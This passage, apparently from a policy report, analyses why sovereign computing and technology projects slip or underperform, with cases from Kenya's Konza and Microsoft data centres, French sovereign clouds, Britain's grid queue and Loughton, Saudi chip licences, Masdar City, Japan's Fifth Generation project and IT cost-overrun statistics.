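Revenue that covered the running costs would still not pay for the building and its equipment. The authority listed the whole Huawei project as KSh19.3 billion of unfinished work and had not begun to charge depreciation on it. If half of that sum is for the data centre and the equipment lasts 15 years, a long life for servers, depreciation would add about KSh640 million a year to the running costs. Revenue would have to be more than six times its current level to cover both, which even full use could not achieve at today's prices.

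The authority plans to expand the centre as demand grows, and adding memory before processors would make sense. Whitehead (2026), in *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*, reports a deal with the American company Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider. It covers cloud services, training and an Outpost, a unit of Amazon's equipment installed on site. Amazon could bring in customers who would never have chosen a state cloud, but it could also take over work that Konza's own servers now do, leaving them less used.

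### France's two sovereign clouds

France's experience had already shown that a state can pay for a cloud company without giving it customers. Around 2010 the government began planning a national cloud service that would keep sensitive data out of the reach of American law. It wanted one provider, but the industrial partners fell out, and in 2012 it backed two, Cloudwatt and Numergy. The Caisse des Dépôts, a public investment institution, committed €75 million to each company for a third of the shares, out of a planned capital of €225 million. The telecoms company Orange and the defence firm Thales owned the rest of Cloudwatt. SFR, another telecoms company, and the computer maker Bull owned the rest of Numergy.

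By 2014 Cloudwatt and Numergy were each selling only a few million euros of services a year. They were dividing a small market while competing with American companies that offered more services and spread their costs over customers worldwide. Orange bought out its partners in Cloudwatt in 2015 and closed the service in early 2020. SFR took over Numergy and absorbed it into its own business services.

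The French state took stakes in both companies but did not commit its own ministries to buy from them. Spread over five years, the same €150 million would have bought €30 million of cloud services a year, several times what the two companies were selling. A guaranteed order of that size might have kept one provider in business long enough to improve. It might also have tied ministries to a worse service, the same risk the EU now takes by buying gigafactory time in advance.

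Gaia-X, which the French and German governments launched in 2020, is an association that writes common rules for cloud and data services and owns no data centres. Its labels are meant to show a buyer where a provider keeps data, which country's law applies and how easily the buyer can switch to a competitor. A small European provider can then sell one service alongside others without having to match everything Amazon offers.

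Gaia-X has no servers of its own, so it avoided the risk of paying for empty ones. The shortage of customers remained, because a label helps a ministry compare providers but does not oblige it to choose a European one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined the association. Scaleway, a French cloud company that helped found it, left in 2021 over the influence of such members. American companies still hold most of the European cloud market.

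### How full are public AI computers?

There is little public evidence on how much state-funded AI computers are used. CNAS and Stanford HAI count projects and machines, not hours of use. The best evidence comes from research supercomputers. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that awards time on some of the country's largest public supercomputers, regularly receives requests for more than twice the hours it can give. A national research machine with experienced users is therefore unlikely to stand idle.

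But those scientists get their computing time free, so a long queue does not show how many would pay enough to cover its cost. Konza's clients are supposed to pay, and they use less than half of its processors. Konza's cloud does ordinary office computing rather than AI, so its figures are only a rough guide to an AI data centre.

Chips can also sit idle while a machine is fully booked. Users often reserve more accelerators than their software can keep busy, or leave them waiting while data loads. If users book 90 per cent of a machine's hours but keep the chips working for half of that time, the chips are busy for 45 per cent of the year. An operator that publishes only the booking rate will appear to have run out of capacity, and may ask for a second machine when better software would free up much of the first.

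A forecaster should therefore find out who is expected to pay before choosing past cases for comparison. Research supercomputers are a reasonable comparison for a machine that scientists use for free, and their record suggests that scientists will fill it. Konza's data centre and the two French clouds are closer matches for a centre that must sell its capacity to firms and ministries.

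## Electricity, land and chips

A government can find money and customers for a computing centre and still open it years late, because the centre also needs a site, a power supply and accelerators. It cannot open until all three are ready.

Suppose a government orders a data centre building and a grid connection in January 2027. The building takes 18 months and the connection takes six years, so the building is ready in July 2028 but the centre can't open until the power arrives in January 2033. Finishing the building six months sooner would not change the opening date, but shortening the connection by a year would bring it forward by a year. The builder could even start as late as July 2031 and still finish in time. A forecaster therefore can't predict this centre's opening date from photographs of the building going up.

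A six-year wait is within the range for British projects, which can wait up to eight years, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026).

### Loughton

In September 2025 Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, announced a campus at Loughton in Essex, just outside London. The project is private, but Nscale announced it alongside a technology partnership between the British and American governments, and Keir Starmer's government had made data centres central to its growth plan. Nscale (2025) billed the site as the UK's largest AI supercomputer. It would start at 50 megawatts (MW), with room to expand to 90, and house 23,040 Nvidia GB300 accelerators, due in the first quarter of 2027, which Microsoft would rent for its Azure cloud service. At 90 MW, the site would use as much electricity a year as about 315,000 typical homes, according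 to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

According to Verdict, the opening date had already slipped from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027, partly because the project was waiting for newer Nvidia chips. Power was due at the end of 2026, at least three months before the new opening date.

In July, Pratty (2026) reported in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* that the site would not get power in time to open in 2027. By September UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid, had warned Nscale that the capacity might not be available until the 2030s. Nscale already had planning permission and an agreement for a 90 MW connection (The Next Web, *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on*). A connection agreement, like an announced budget, therefore does not show when a project will be delivered. Outsiders also need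 to know the connection date and which other works have to finish first.

UK Power Networks would not discuss Loughton. But it told The Register, a technology news site, that many data centres could join its local network but were waiting for work on the national transmission network, which carries power over long distances and belongs to other companies (Slashdot, *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up*, 2026). Nscale also blamed a "London-wide grid issue". If both are right, work on the site would not speed up the connection.

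In October 2026 the Telegraph and the BBC reported that Microsoft, the site's only announced customer, had pulled out. Microsoft declined to comment, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal. The most likely reason is the delay in getting power to the site. Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and that Nscale has disclosed agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion. This suggests that Microsoft objected to the site rather than to Nscale. But Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) reports that shares in rival data-centre developers had plunged that week, and if Microsoft simply wanted less capacity, the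 delay would have given it a good excuse to leave.

The withdrawal also affects Microsoft's promise to invest $30 billion in Britain from 2025 to 2028, which it said would enable it to build the country's largest supercomputer with Nscale. A site that gets its power in the 2030s falls outside those years. Microsoft could still keep its pledge by spending the full $30 billion elsewhere in Britain, without building the supercomputer.

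Delays of this kind are common. Pratty cites estimates by the research firm Sightline Climate that 26 per cent of data-centre capacity was delayed in 2025, and that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be delayed. These are shares of capacity in a single year. A project can slip in any year before it opens, so its chance of slipping at least once is probably higher.

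### Britain's queue for the grid

The queue for large new electricity connections in Great Britain grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, attributes about 73 GW of this to some 315 data-centre projects. Peak demand for the whole country was 45 GW. Existing UK data centres have a capacity of about 1.6 GW, according to a speaker in the House of Commons, so the projects in the queue would need more than 45 times as much. Ofgem's press release gives both "at least 80" GW and 73 GW for these projects, but either figure is far more than developers are likely to build. At Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per MW, the 73 GW would cost £693 billion, or about 23 per cent of a year's GDP.

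Many developers join the grid queue without a firm plan to build, because joining is cheap and land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection. If a developer makes ten applications at £100,000 each, and a connection adds £20 million to the value of one site, selling that site covers the cost of all ten applications 20 times over. The developer can then drop the other nine. Ofgem found that at least 9 GW of projects had entered the queue as batteries and then switched to data centres.

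Projects that may never be built hold places in the queue for grid connections, so engineers have to plan around them and developers who are ready to build have to wait behind them. Land is therefore a smaller obstacle than it looks. Konza had 5,000 acres and Britain has plenty of fields, but few sites have a large power supply.

Ofgem proposes that developers of data centres above 40 MW put up security of between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW when they accept a connection offer. They would get it back when the power is switched on and lose it if they drop out. At the middle of that range, the developer with ten sites would have to put up £475 million if each site needed 100 MW, and would lose £427.5 million by dropping nine of them. For Loughton's 90 MW, the security would be between £21 million and £64 million, a small share of a £2 billion project.

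Developers would also have to show progress at set stages, including that they had a credible customer for the computing. This rule could hurt honest projects. Loughton lost its only announced customer after its developer learned that the site's power would be late, and a site without a customer could then lose its place in the queue for power. Ofgem intended to decide on both measures later in 2026.

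The government and the National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans the grid, are working on the queue too. In March 2026, ministers consulted on using new legal powers to identify strategically important projects that could then receive priority. Government AI Growth Zones offer help with planning and grid access, and cheaper energy from 2027. However, Verdict reported that several, including Culham in Oxfordshire, had yet to find private investors. Ofgem says earlier reforms of the wider connections system have brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years.

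Whether any of this would help Loughton depends on what it is waiting for. If speculative projects are holding existing capacity, removing them could free some for Nscale quite quickly. If the transmission network around London needs new equipment, a shorter queue may reduce how much engineers have to build, but some construction would still be needed. UK Power Networks' remark suggests that new equipment is needed. Giving one project priority also delays others unless total capacity grows, so a forecaster should not assume that every national AI site can get priority at the same time.

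### Generating power on site

Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. More than 100 British projects were considering gas generation by the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web. Nscale was reportedly in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. In November 2026 the Japanese company NTT DATA agreed to install 900 MW of Bloom's cells at data centres around the world, with the first shipments in 2027 (Power Online, *NTT DATA Announces Agreement With Bloom Energy*).

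On-site power replaces the slowest input with a faster one. If the government in the earlier example could install gas generators in two years, its centre would open in January 2029 instead of January 2033. Installing them faster would bring the opening forward by at most six months, because the building takes until July 2028.

In exchange, the developer takes on new problems. A gas plant needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity, spare generators in case one breaks down, and its own permits. In Cardiff, a developer proposed a temporary 49.9 MW plant, just under the size that requires the Welsh government's approval, according to DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center*. Gas also adds emissions. Running Loughton at 90 MW all year takes about 788 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the site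 would emit roughly 315,000 tonnes a year, which would conflict with a government's efforts to clean up its electricity.

On-site gas does not necessarily make a project affordable, and a site with enough power can still fail if that power costs too much. OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026, and National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that Britain's industrial electricity prices were already the highest in Europe.

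Local opposition can also delay projects. The council in Loughton objected to Nscale's plans partly because it feared higher bills for residents, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*, though the project still won permission. The Next Web reports that New York became the first US state to freeze new data centres in 2026, and that Scotland's governing party wants a moratorium. An objection to one site usually delays it by months, while a freeze stops every project that has not yet won permission and can last as long as its political supporters remain in office.

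### Why Kenya's Microsoft data centre stalled

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. It would run on geothermal power at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and provide Azure services to governments and businesses across East Africa. The target date was May 2026. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Kenyan officials and Microsoft executives recognised at a meeting in August 2025 that they would miss that date, and the developers had not broken ground by September.

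Ruto blames a lack of electricity for the stalled data centre. Kimani (2026), in *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*, quotes him telling Kenyans in Qatar in November 2025 that it needed 1,000 MW when the whole country had 2,300 MW. The following spring he said it would take a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 MW. He said that on either figure Kenya would have to switch off half the country. Half is more than his figures imply, but the problem is as serious as he suggests.

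Another explanation in press reports is that the Kenyan government would not commit to buying a set amount of the centre's capacity every year. Officials told Semafor anonymously that the technology ministry took a concept note to the National Treasury in 2025 to unlock funding for the project, and that the Treasury did not approve it. Semafor does not specify what the funding was for, but the officials' account fits the press reports, because a promise to pay for computing every year would normally need the Treasury's agreement.

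The two explanations predict different things.

| If this happened | Power is the obstacle | The purchase guarantee is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The companies could start with a small first phase | They would build it | They would still wait for a buyer |
| Kenya added several hundred megawatts of supply | The project would revive | Little would change |
| A large customer signed a long contract | Little would change until supply grew | The project would revive |
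| Other firms planned centres of similar size in Kenya | Those would stall too | Those with customers would go ahead |

The first row counts against the president's account. At Ofgem's average cost of about $13 million per MW, $1 billion buys a data centre of about 77 MW, not 1,000 MW. Even if building in Kenya cost half as much, it would buy about 154 MW, or 5 per cent of the country's capacity. The 1,000 MW figure probably refers to a much larger campus that the companies might have built later. A power shortage would explain why Kenya could not have that campus, but it explains less well why there was no first phase.

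Other evidence also suggests that electricity had not ruled the project out. Ruto said he learned of the power problem after returning from the United States, but his technology ministry was still asking the Treasury for money for the project in 2025. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, began building a 44 MW data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, in September 2025. Ruto also had a reason to emphasise power, because he was using the stalled data centre to justify raising $38 billion for energy and other large projects.

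Electricity supply may still have mattered. He also disclosed that Kenya was cutting power to some users every evening between 5 pm and 10 pm, and a data centre has to run through those hours. New geothermal wells take years to drill, so two years was a very short time to supply even 77 MW from Olkaria.

A treasury might hesitate over a guarantee of this size. To recover $1 billion over ten years with a 10 per cent return, the companies would need about $163 million a year before running costs. A promise to cover only a tenth of that would cost Kenya $16 million a year, while the state's own data centre at Konza earned about $1 million in the year to June 2025. The purchase guarantee is therefore the better explanation for the missing first phase, though this explanation rests on anonymous officials and press reports, and neither company has confirmed it.

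Philip Thigo, Kenya's special technology envoy, denies that the project has stalled. He says that Ruto was arguing for more electricity generation and that Kenya will have at least 10,000 MW by 2030. Kenya's generating capacity would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year for four years to reach that level. May 2026 passed without a data centre, so the project has missed its target.

### Chips that need a licence

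American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips that governments want, and the US government controls who may buy the most powerful ones. In October 2023 it began to require a Commerce Department licence for sales of these chips to dozens of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, where most of them are manufactured. A government that needs a licence cannot issue it itself or get it sooner by spending more.

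In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, with 18,000 GB300 accelerators, the model planned for Loughton. The US Commerce Department did not clear large sales to Humain until November 2025, when it authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

A six-month wait for a US export licence may or may not delay an opening. Suppose a building takes 18 months and the buyer applies for the licence when construction starts. If the factory delivers the chips nine months after the licence is granted, they arrive in month 15, before the building is ready. If delivery takes 15 months, they arrive in month 21, and the wait for the licence delays the opening by three months. A buyer can avoid that by applying before construction starts, provided that the US government is ready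 to decide.

The November authorisation also covered only a small part of what Humain plans. At Loughton's ratio of 23,040 chips to 50 MW, the 35,000 chips authorised need about 76 MW, or 5 per cent of the 1.5 GW campus that Humain and DataVolt are building at Oxagon. A licence for the first phase is weak evidence that the last will be licensed, so a forecaster needs to compare the number of chips licensed with the number promised.

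Engineers can estimate how long a substation will take to build, but American export licences for advanced chips are harder to forecast because the policy can change within months. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, and in May the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Chinese AI chips are not an easy substitute, because the Commerce Department warned that same month that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

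The risk depends heavily on the buyer. Saudi Arabia has abundant land and energy, but Humain was held up waiting for a licence from Washington. Britain did not need that kind of licence, but Loughton ran out of time waiting for the grid. A single average delay for "sovereign compute" would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to estimate when each input will be available in each country and use the latest date.

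## Technology that ages while the project is built

When a project waits six years for electricity, the technology its planners chose at the start also gets six years older. Planners have to choose early because engineers cannot design a building or draft a contract without knowing what will go inside. Meanwhile, other companies keep improving their products, and when the project opens, users compare it with whatever they could buy instead.

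Suppose a ministry approves a specialised system that is three times as good for the money as the ordinary product, and the ordinary product improves by 25 per cent a year. If the system opens after four years, it is still 23 per cent better. The two are equal after about five years, and after ten the ministry's system is only a third as good, even though it still meets its contract.

Planners can limit the loss by choosing the technology late or by switching to another. Switching is expensive if they have designed the rest of the project around the original choice, as the planners of Masdar City did.

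### The pods under Masdar City

Abu Dhabi's government launched Masdar City in 2006 and broke ground near the emirate's airport in February 2008. Euromoney's *Masdar* put the budget at $22 billion and completion in 2016, and reported that the city's promoters called it the world's first zero-carbon, zero-waste city. The plan was for 50,000 residents, 40,000 commuters and no cars.

Driverless electric pods would replace cars. According to Limn's *Introducing the PRT*, 1,800 pods would serve 87 stations along 23 miles (37 kilometres) of track. The track would run at basement level, so the builders would have to raise the whole city about 20 feet above the ground. An unproven transport system therefore determined the foundations of every building.

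In October 2010 the developer limited the pods and the raised platform to the Masdar Institute, a graduate university on the site. Evwind's *Masdar City Master Plan Progress Update*, which reprints the announcement, attributes the decision to changes in technology and the market. The pod route that opened that November is about 1.4 kilometres long and has two stations, according to *Masdar City PRT*, a page by the pods' supplier, 2getthere. That is 4 per cent of the planned length.

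Cost probably ended Masdar's pod network, and electric cars, scooters and bikes then removed any reason to revive it. Limn reports that executives dropped the network because of the cost. Managers later blamed electric cars. Chris Wan, then the city's design manager, said in *Masdar's zero-carbon dream could become world's first green ghost town* (Goldenberg, 2016) that they had not foreseen how quickly such cars would develop. But few electric cars were on sale when the developer cut the network, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The pods also had practical faults. A bird on the track could stop them, sand collected in the door runners, and visitors at an open day queued for 20 to 30 minutes.

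The 2008 financial crisis had already slowed the city by reducing demand for housing, limiting access to finance and leading the parent company to demand the same returns as it earned elsewhere (Elgendy, 2024, *Masdar City*). The completion date moved from 2016 to between 2020 and 2025, and then to 2030. By late 2023 managers had stopped giving a date, the Associated Press reported. About 15,000 people lived or worked there by then, but only a third were residents, so the city had about 5,000 of the 50,000 residents promised for 2016. Builders had developed less than a sixth of the planned area.

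The zero-carbon goal lasted until 2016. In 2010 the developer stopped requiring the city to generate all its own power, a target that one Gulf energy consultant called "a pretty tough challenge" in *Abu Dhabi shifts plans for $22B clean-energy city* (Schreck, 2010). Six years later Wan said the city would get only about halfway to zero. He argued that the parent company could produce more clean energy for the same money at a large solar farm elsewhere. That is probably true and a good reason to build the solar farm, but Masdar was supposed to demonstrate that a whole city could be zero-carbon, which a distant solar farm cannot do.

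### What Masdar gained from being late

Masdar's managers say that building slowly has improved the city. Wan told the Associated Press that the earliest buildings cut energy use by 40 per cent, the best that was commercially viable at the time, and that the same methods now produce buildings with net-zero energy use. Elgendy's account of NZ1, an office block finished in 2023 that generates all its energy on site, supports him. If the developer had finished the city by 2016, nearly all its buildings would have had the older, less efficient designs.

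The managers also point to the city's success as a research and business district. It had more than 2,500 registered companies by July 2026, according to Aletihad (2026), well above the 1,500 in the original plan. Registration is a weak measure, though, because a company can get a licence in a day for as little as 7,000 dirhams (about $1,900). Wan admitted in 2016 that many of the companies there at the time had little more than a hot desk. Counts of people are better evidence. In 2016 fewer than 2,000 people worked in the city, and its 300 residents were all students. By 2023 it had roughly 10,000 workers as well as its 5,000 residents. Developers are still adding homes, and TradeArabia's *Taraf starts enabling works on 132-unit Masdar City development* (2026) reports that buyers took all 130 villas in one new scheme at its launch.

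Many of Masdar City's best-known tenants now work on AI. They include G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the stalled data centre in Kenya, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Zawya's *Masdar City Free Zone introduces specialized AI business package* also lists G42's subsidiary Core42, the drug-discovery firm Insilico Medicine and the Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon language models. The 2006 plan was for clean-energy companies, but AI firms can use the same offices, whereas the basement tracks could have served only the pods.

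Federico Cugurullo, who studies sustainable cities at Trinity College Dublin, told the Associated Press that Masdar was "not a good model for future cities". He thinks it concentrated on attracting clean-energy companies and neglected housing for ordinary people. Wan replied that the only real failure is "the failure to start", and that the world would not be better off if Masdar had never existed. That standard is too low for a $22 billion plan, since the money could have paid for something else. Masdar works as a business district, but it missed its targets for residents, carbon and completion by a wide margin.

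### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was Japan's attempt to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it in 1982 and, with private companies, founded a research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the target as building, within ten years, a 1,000-processor prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

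The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. If Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, a rule that defines grandparents lets the computer conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Each application of a rule is one logical inference. Prolog, the language ICOT first adopted, tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another when one fails.

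Hundreds of processors cannot easily run Prolog's automatic search at the same time. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that ICOT's researchers therefore moved to a kind of language that commits to the first rule whose conditions are met. Their version, KL1, suited parallel machines better, but programmers lost the automatic search.

Manufacturers built five models of computer with special instructions and circuits for KL1. The largest had 512 processors and could apply a rule about 250 million times a second, according to *What is PIM?*, an ICOT information sheet. This speed was within the target range, though the machine had only half the planned number of processors. A theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. The project took 11 years instead of ten and cost about ¥54 billion, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation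 Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. ICOT concluded that it had achieved its initial goal, and it had met its target for speed.

Hardly anyone outside the project could use the result. *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994) lists the obstacles: the machines were experimental and expensive, their operating system was unfamiliar, and KL1 was their only high-level language, so they could not run software that people already had. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project, mainly to move ICOT's software onto ordinary computers. Its researchers wrote KLIC, a program that translates KL1 into C, which most computers could run.

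Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that KLIC made 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). One of ICOT's specialised processors made 300,000 to 600,000 rule applications per second. The two units are roughly equivalent, so the DEC computer was as fast as six to twelve specialised processors. ICOT's largest machine was still as fast as about 68 of the DEC computers, but a buyer could get the DEC without waiting for a national project.

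Chikayama's team also ran KLIC on one of ICOT's own machines. On average, KLIC's ordinary compiled code was about as fast as the version written to use the machine's special circuits, a result Chikayama called "unexpected". The test favoured KLIC somewhat, because its code did not have to support parallel work and used memory more compactly. Even so, the special circuits had added much less speed than their designers expected.

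*ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) summarises the main criticism that ICOT naively tried to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. Microprocessor makers could spread the cost of each new design over many buyers, while ICOT had only its own researchers. The *New York Times* story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* judged that ICOT's direction had seemed wise in 1982 but that the computer industry had moved in another by 1992. Persistence, usually counted among Japan's strengths, had become a liability. MITI's own evaluation committee valued the research but found it too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years.

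### Did the project pay off in people?

Some people who knew the project well thought its main product was trained researchers. Tick, an American computer scientist who worked at ICOT in 1987 and 1988, wrote that it brought together engineers from rival companies, connected them with universities and produced an unusually high share of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation. Uchida reports that about 30 researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. The *New York Times* estimated that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with developing valuable expertise in parallel computing and programming languages.

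The evidence for this training benefit is weak. Tick called his opinions unsubstantiated, and he had received a grant to work at ICOT. The Japanese companies would have trained many of the same engineers during the 1980s without the project, and Tick accepted that manufacturers could have learned to design processors by building more conventional ones. He recommended a permanent research institute, which could train people without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline. If training was the project's best result, such an institute would have been a more direct way to achieve it.

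### What a three-year delay does to an order of chips

Most sovereign compute projects avoid ICOT's mistake by buying the same accelerators as commercial AI companies, so existing software runs on them. They can still end up with old chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar for leading AI chips rises by about 30 per cent a year. The estimate is based on raw calculating speed. Gains on real AI work can be larger or smaller, so it makes sense to try other rates too.

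Suppose a government orders 10,000 accelerators for $400 million to equip a centre due to open in 2027, but the centre opens in 2030. If performance per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year, the same $400 million would buy about 2.2 times as much performance in 2030 as in 2027.

| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | What $400 million buys in 2030, counted in 2027 chips | Cost in 2030 of matching the original order |
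|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17,300 | $231 million |
| 30% | 22,000 | $182 million |
| 50% | 33,800 | $119 million |

At the middle rate, a government that insists on the original chips at the original price pays $218 million more than the computing is worth by 2030, even though all 10,000 promised accelerators arrive.

The loss is larger for a centre that has to sell its computing time. If an hour on one of these chips rents for $2 in 2027 and the price falls in line with the cost of computing, it rents for 91 cents in 2030. With running costs of 40 cents an hour, the margin falls 68 per cent, from $1.60 to 51 cents. Rents do not always fall this smoothly, because a shortage can keep old chips valuable for years. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so old ones are a particularly poor choice for a site with a limited grid connection.

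The simplest protection is to order the chips last. A government that knows its power will arrive in 2030 has no reason to choose chips in 2027, unless it expects a shortage or needs to apply early for an export licence. It can also sign a contract that specifies computing capacity at delivery instead of a particular chip. The supplier can then use newer chips, but if the price stays at $400 million, the supplier keeps the saving. To get the saving itself, the government could fix the budget and set the quantity from market prices shortly before delivery. It would then receive the equivalent of 22,000 of the original chips, but if a shortage drove prices up, it would receive less than planned.

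The EU's gigafactory call specifies computing capacity, measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first went on sale in 2022. That protects the EU from paying for obsolete equipment, but the target still becomes outdated. A site planned in 2026 that reaches 75,000 units in 2029 will have met its target in full, but by then the same money would buy about 2.2 times as much computing at the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates.

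### National language models

A language model can become outdated even faster than the chips that trained it. A useful measure of a new model's lag is how old the oldest open-weight model that performs about as well is when the new model is released. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a large lag means the country could have had the same general ability months earlier at little cost.

This lag varies between national models. The Technology Innovation Institute at Masdar City released Falcon 180B in September 2023 with no lag, as it scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2, then the leading open-weight model, on a widely used set of tests. By April 2024, however, Meta's Llama 3 was clearly better with fewer than half as many parameters, which made it cheaper to run. South Korea's A.X K1 appeared at the end of 2025. SK Telecom reported that it slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3.1,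 a Chinese model about four months old, on tests of mathematics and coding. Switzerland's Apertus was further behind when it came out in September 2025. On its developers' tests of general language ability, the larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, which was more than a year old.

The results for two of these three models come from their own developers, and test scores are only a rough guide to usefulness. But the comparison suggests that money and speed can nearly close the gap for a short time. The Swiss model lagged partly because its developers chose to publish their training data and leave out material whose owners had objected to its use. A canton translating confidential documents may reasonably prefer a model built this way to one that scores higher.

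Governments that adapt a foreign model instead of training their own can still fall behind. Suppose a ministry picks the best open-weight model in January 2027, spends eight months adapting it to the national language, and spends another ten on security checks and procurement. When the service opens in July 2028, the underlying model is at least 18 months old. If the ministry has kept its language data and test questions separate from the model, it can quickly adapt a newer one. ICOT's researchers had to do something similar with KLIC, but only after the main project had ended.

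General scores are also a poor guide to how well a model handles a language with few speakers, in which even the best open-weight model may still make basic mistakes. Zawya's press release calls Jais, Core42's Arabic model, the best of its kind in the world, but that could stop being true when the next model comes out. Just before launch, a government can test its own model and the newest open-weight one on the same local tasks, such as answering tax questions in the national language. If the open-weight model does better, the ministry should build its service on that one and keep the national model for work where control over the data matters more than quality.

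## National software systems

A single software system for a whole country is harder to finish than a translation service, and much harder to change. A ministry can replace the language model inside a translation service fairly easily, because the service does one job and little else depends on it.

A national software system has many connected parts. A hospital's patient record software, for example, has to exchange data with its appointment, pharmacy, X-ray and laboratory software. Ten programs can have up to 45 connections between them, and 100 programs can have up to 4,950. Real systems need only some of these, but a change at one end of a connection can break the software at the other.

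A minister chooses the system, and most of its users did not ask for it. Nurses and clerks have to give up software they already know. Switching disrupts their work immediately, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as a doctor in another city who can now read a patient's notes.

Governments also tend to sign contracts before they know what users need. Suppose a contract asks for appointment booking, and clinics later say they have to book interpreters too. The ministry and the supplier will disagree about whether this is part of the job or extra work.

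### What a fat tail does to an average

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014 at a total cost of $56.5 billion. The researchers asked 367 firms for data, and the 29 that agreed supplied records of 2,739 projects, some of them carried out for clients. The other 2,653 came from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The data include both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects.

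The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few cost many times what was planned. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise a workflow, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

These overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than a bell curve implies. They fit a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks by the same proportion each time the size doubles. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted their curve to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, and the share of those that cost at least x times the estimate is (x/2)^(−1.3). Out of 1,000 such projects, about 406 would cost at least four times the estimate, 165 at least eight times and 67 at least 16 times. Under a bell curve, the chance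 would shrink faster with each doubling, and overruns of 16 times would almost never happen.

An invented power law with rounder numbers shows the effect on an average. Suppose 1,023 projects overrun. Of these, 512 cost twice their estimate, 256 cost four times, 128 cost eight times, and so on up to a single project that costs 1,024 times its estimate. Each group has half as many projects as the one before, but the cost multiple doubles, so all ten groups add the same amount to the total. The average project costs about ten times its estimate. With about a million projects there would be 20 groups, and the average would be about 20 times the estimate. The average never settles, and it depends mostly on how many projects the researcher has collected.

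The curve fitted to the actual data has a stable average of about 8.7 times the estimate, although half the projects in the tail cost less than 3.4 times their estimates. But when Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked only at projects that cost more than about seven times their estimates, the tail was fatter still and had no stable average. They conclude that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. This is too strong as a literal claim, because governments have limited money and eventually cancel runaway projects, but it is a sound practical warning. The average overrun of 73 per cent for IT projects in the Oxford database is more likely to be too low than too high, since a larger sample would probably include a worse disaster.

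The sample leaves out cancelled projects, and including them would probably have made the results worse. Most of the projects were small, with half estimated at $700,000 or less. The largest estimate was $594 million, so none began as a megaproject. The researchers split the projects into three equal groups by size and found similar tails in each, but even the top group probably included many projects of only a few million dollars.

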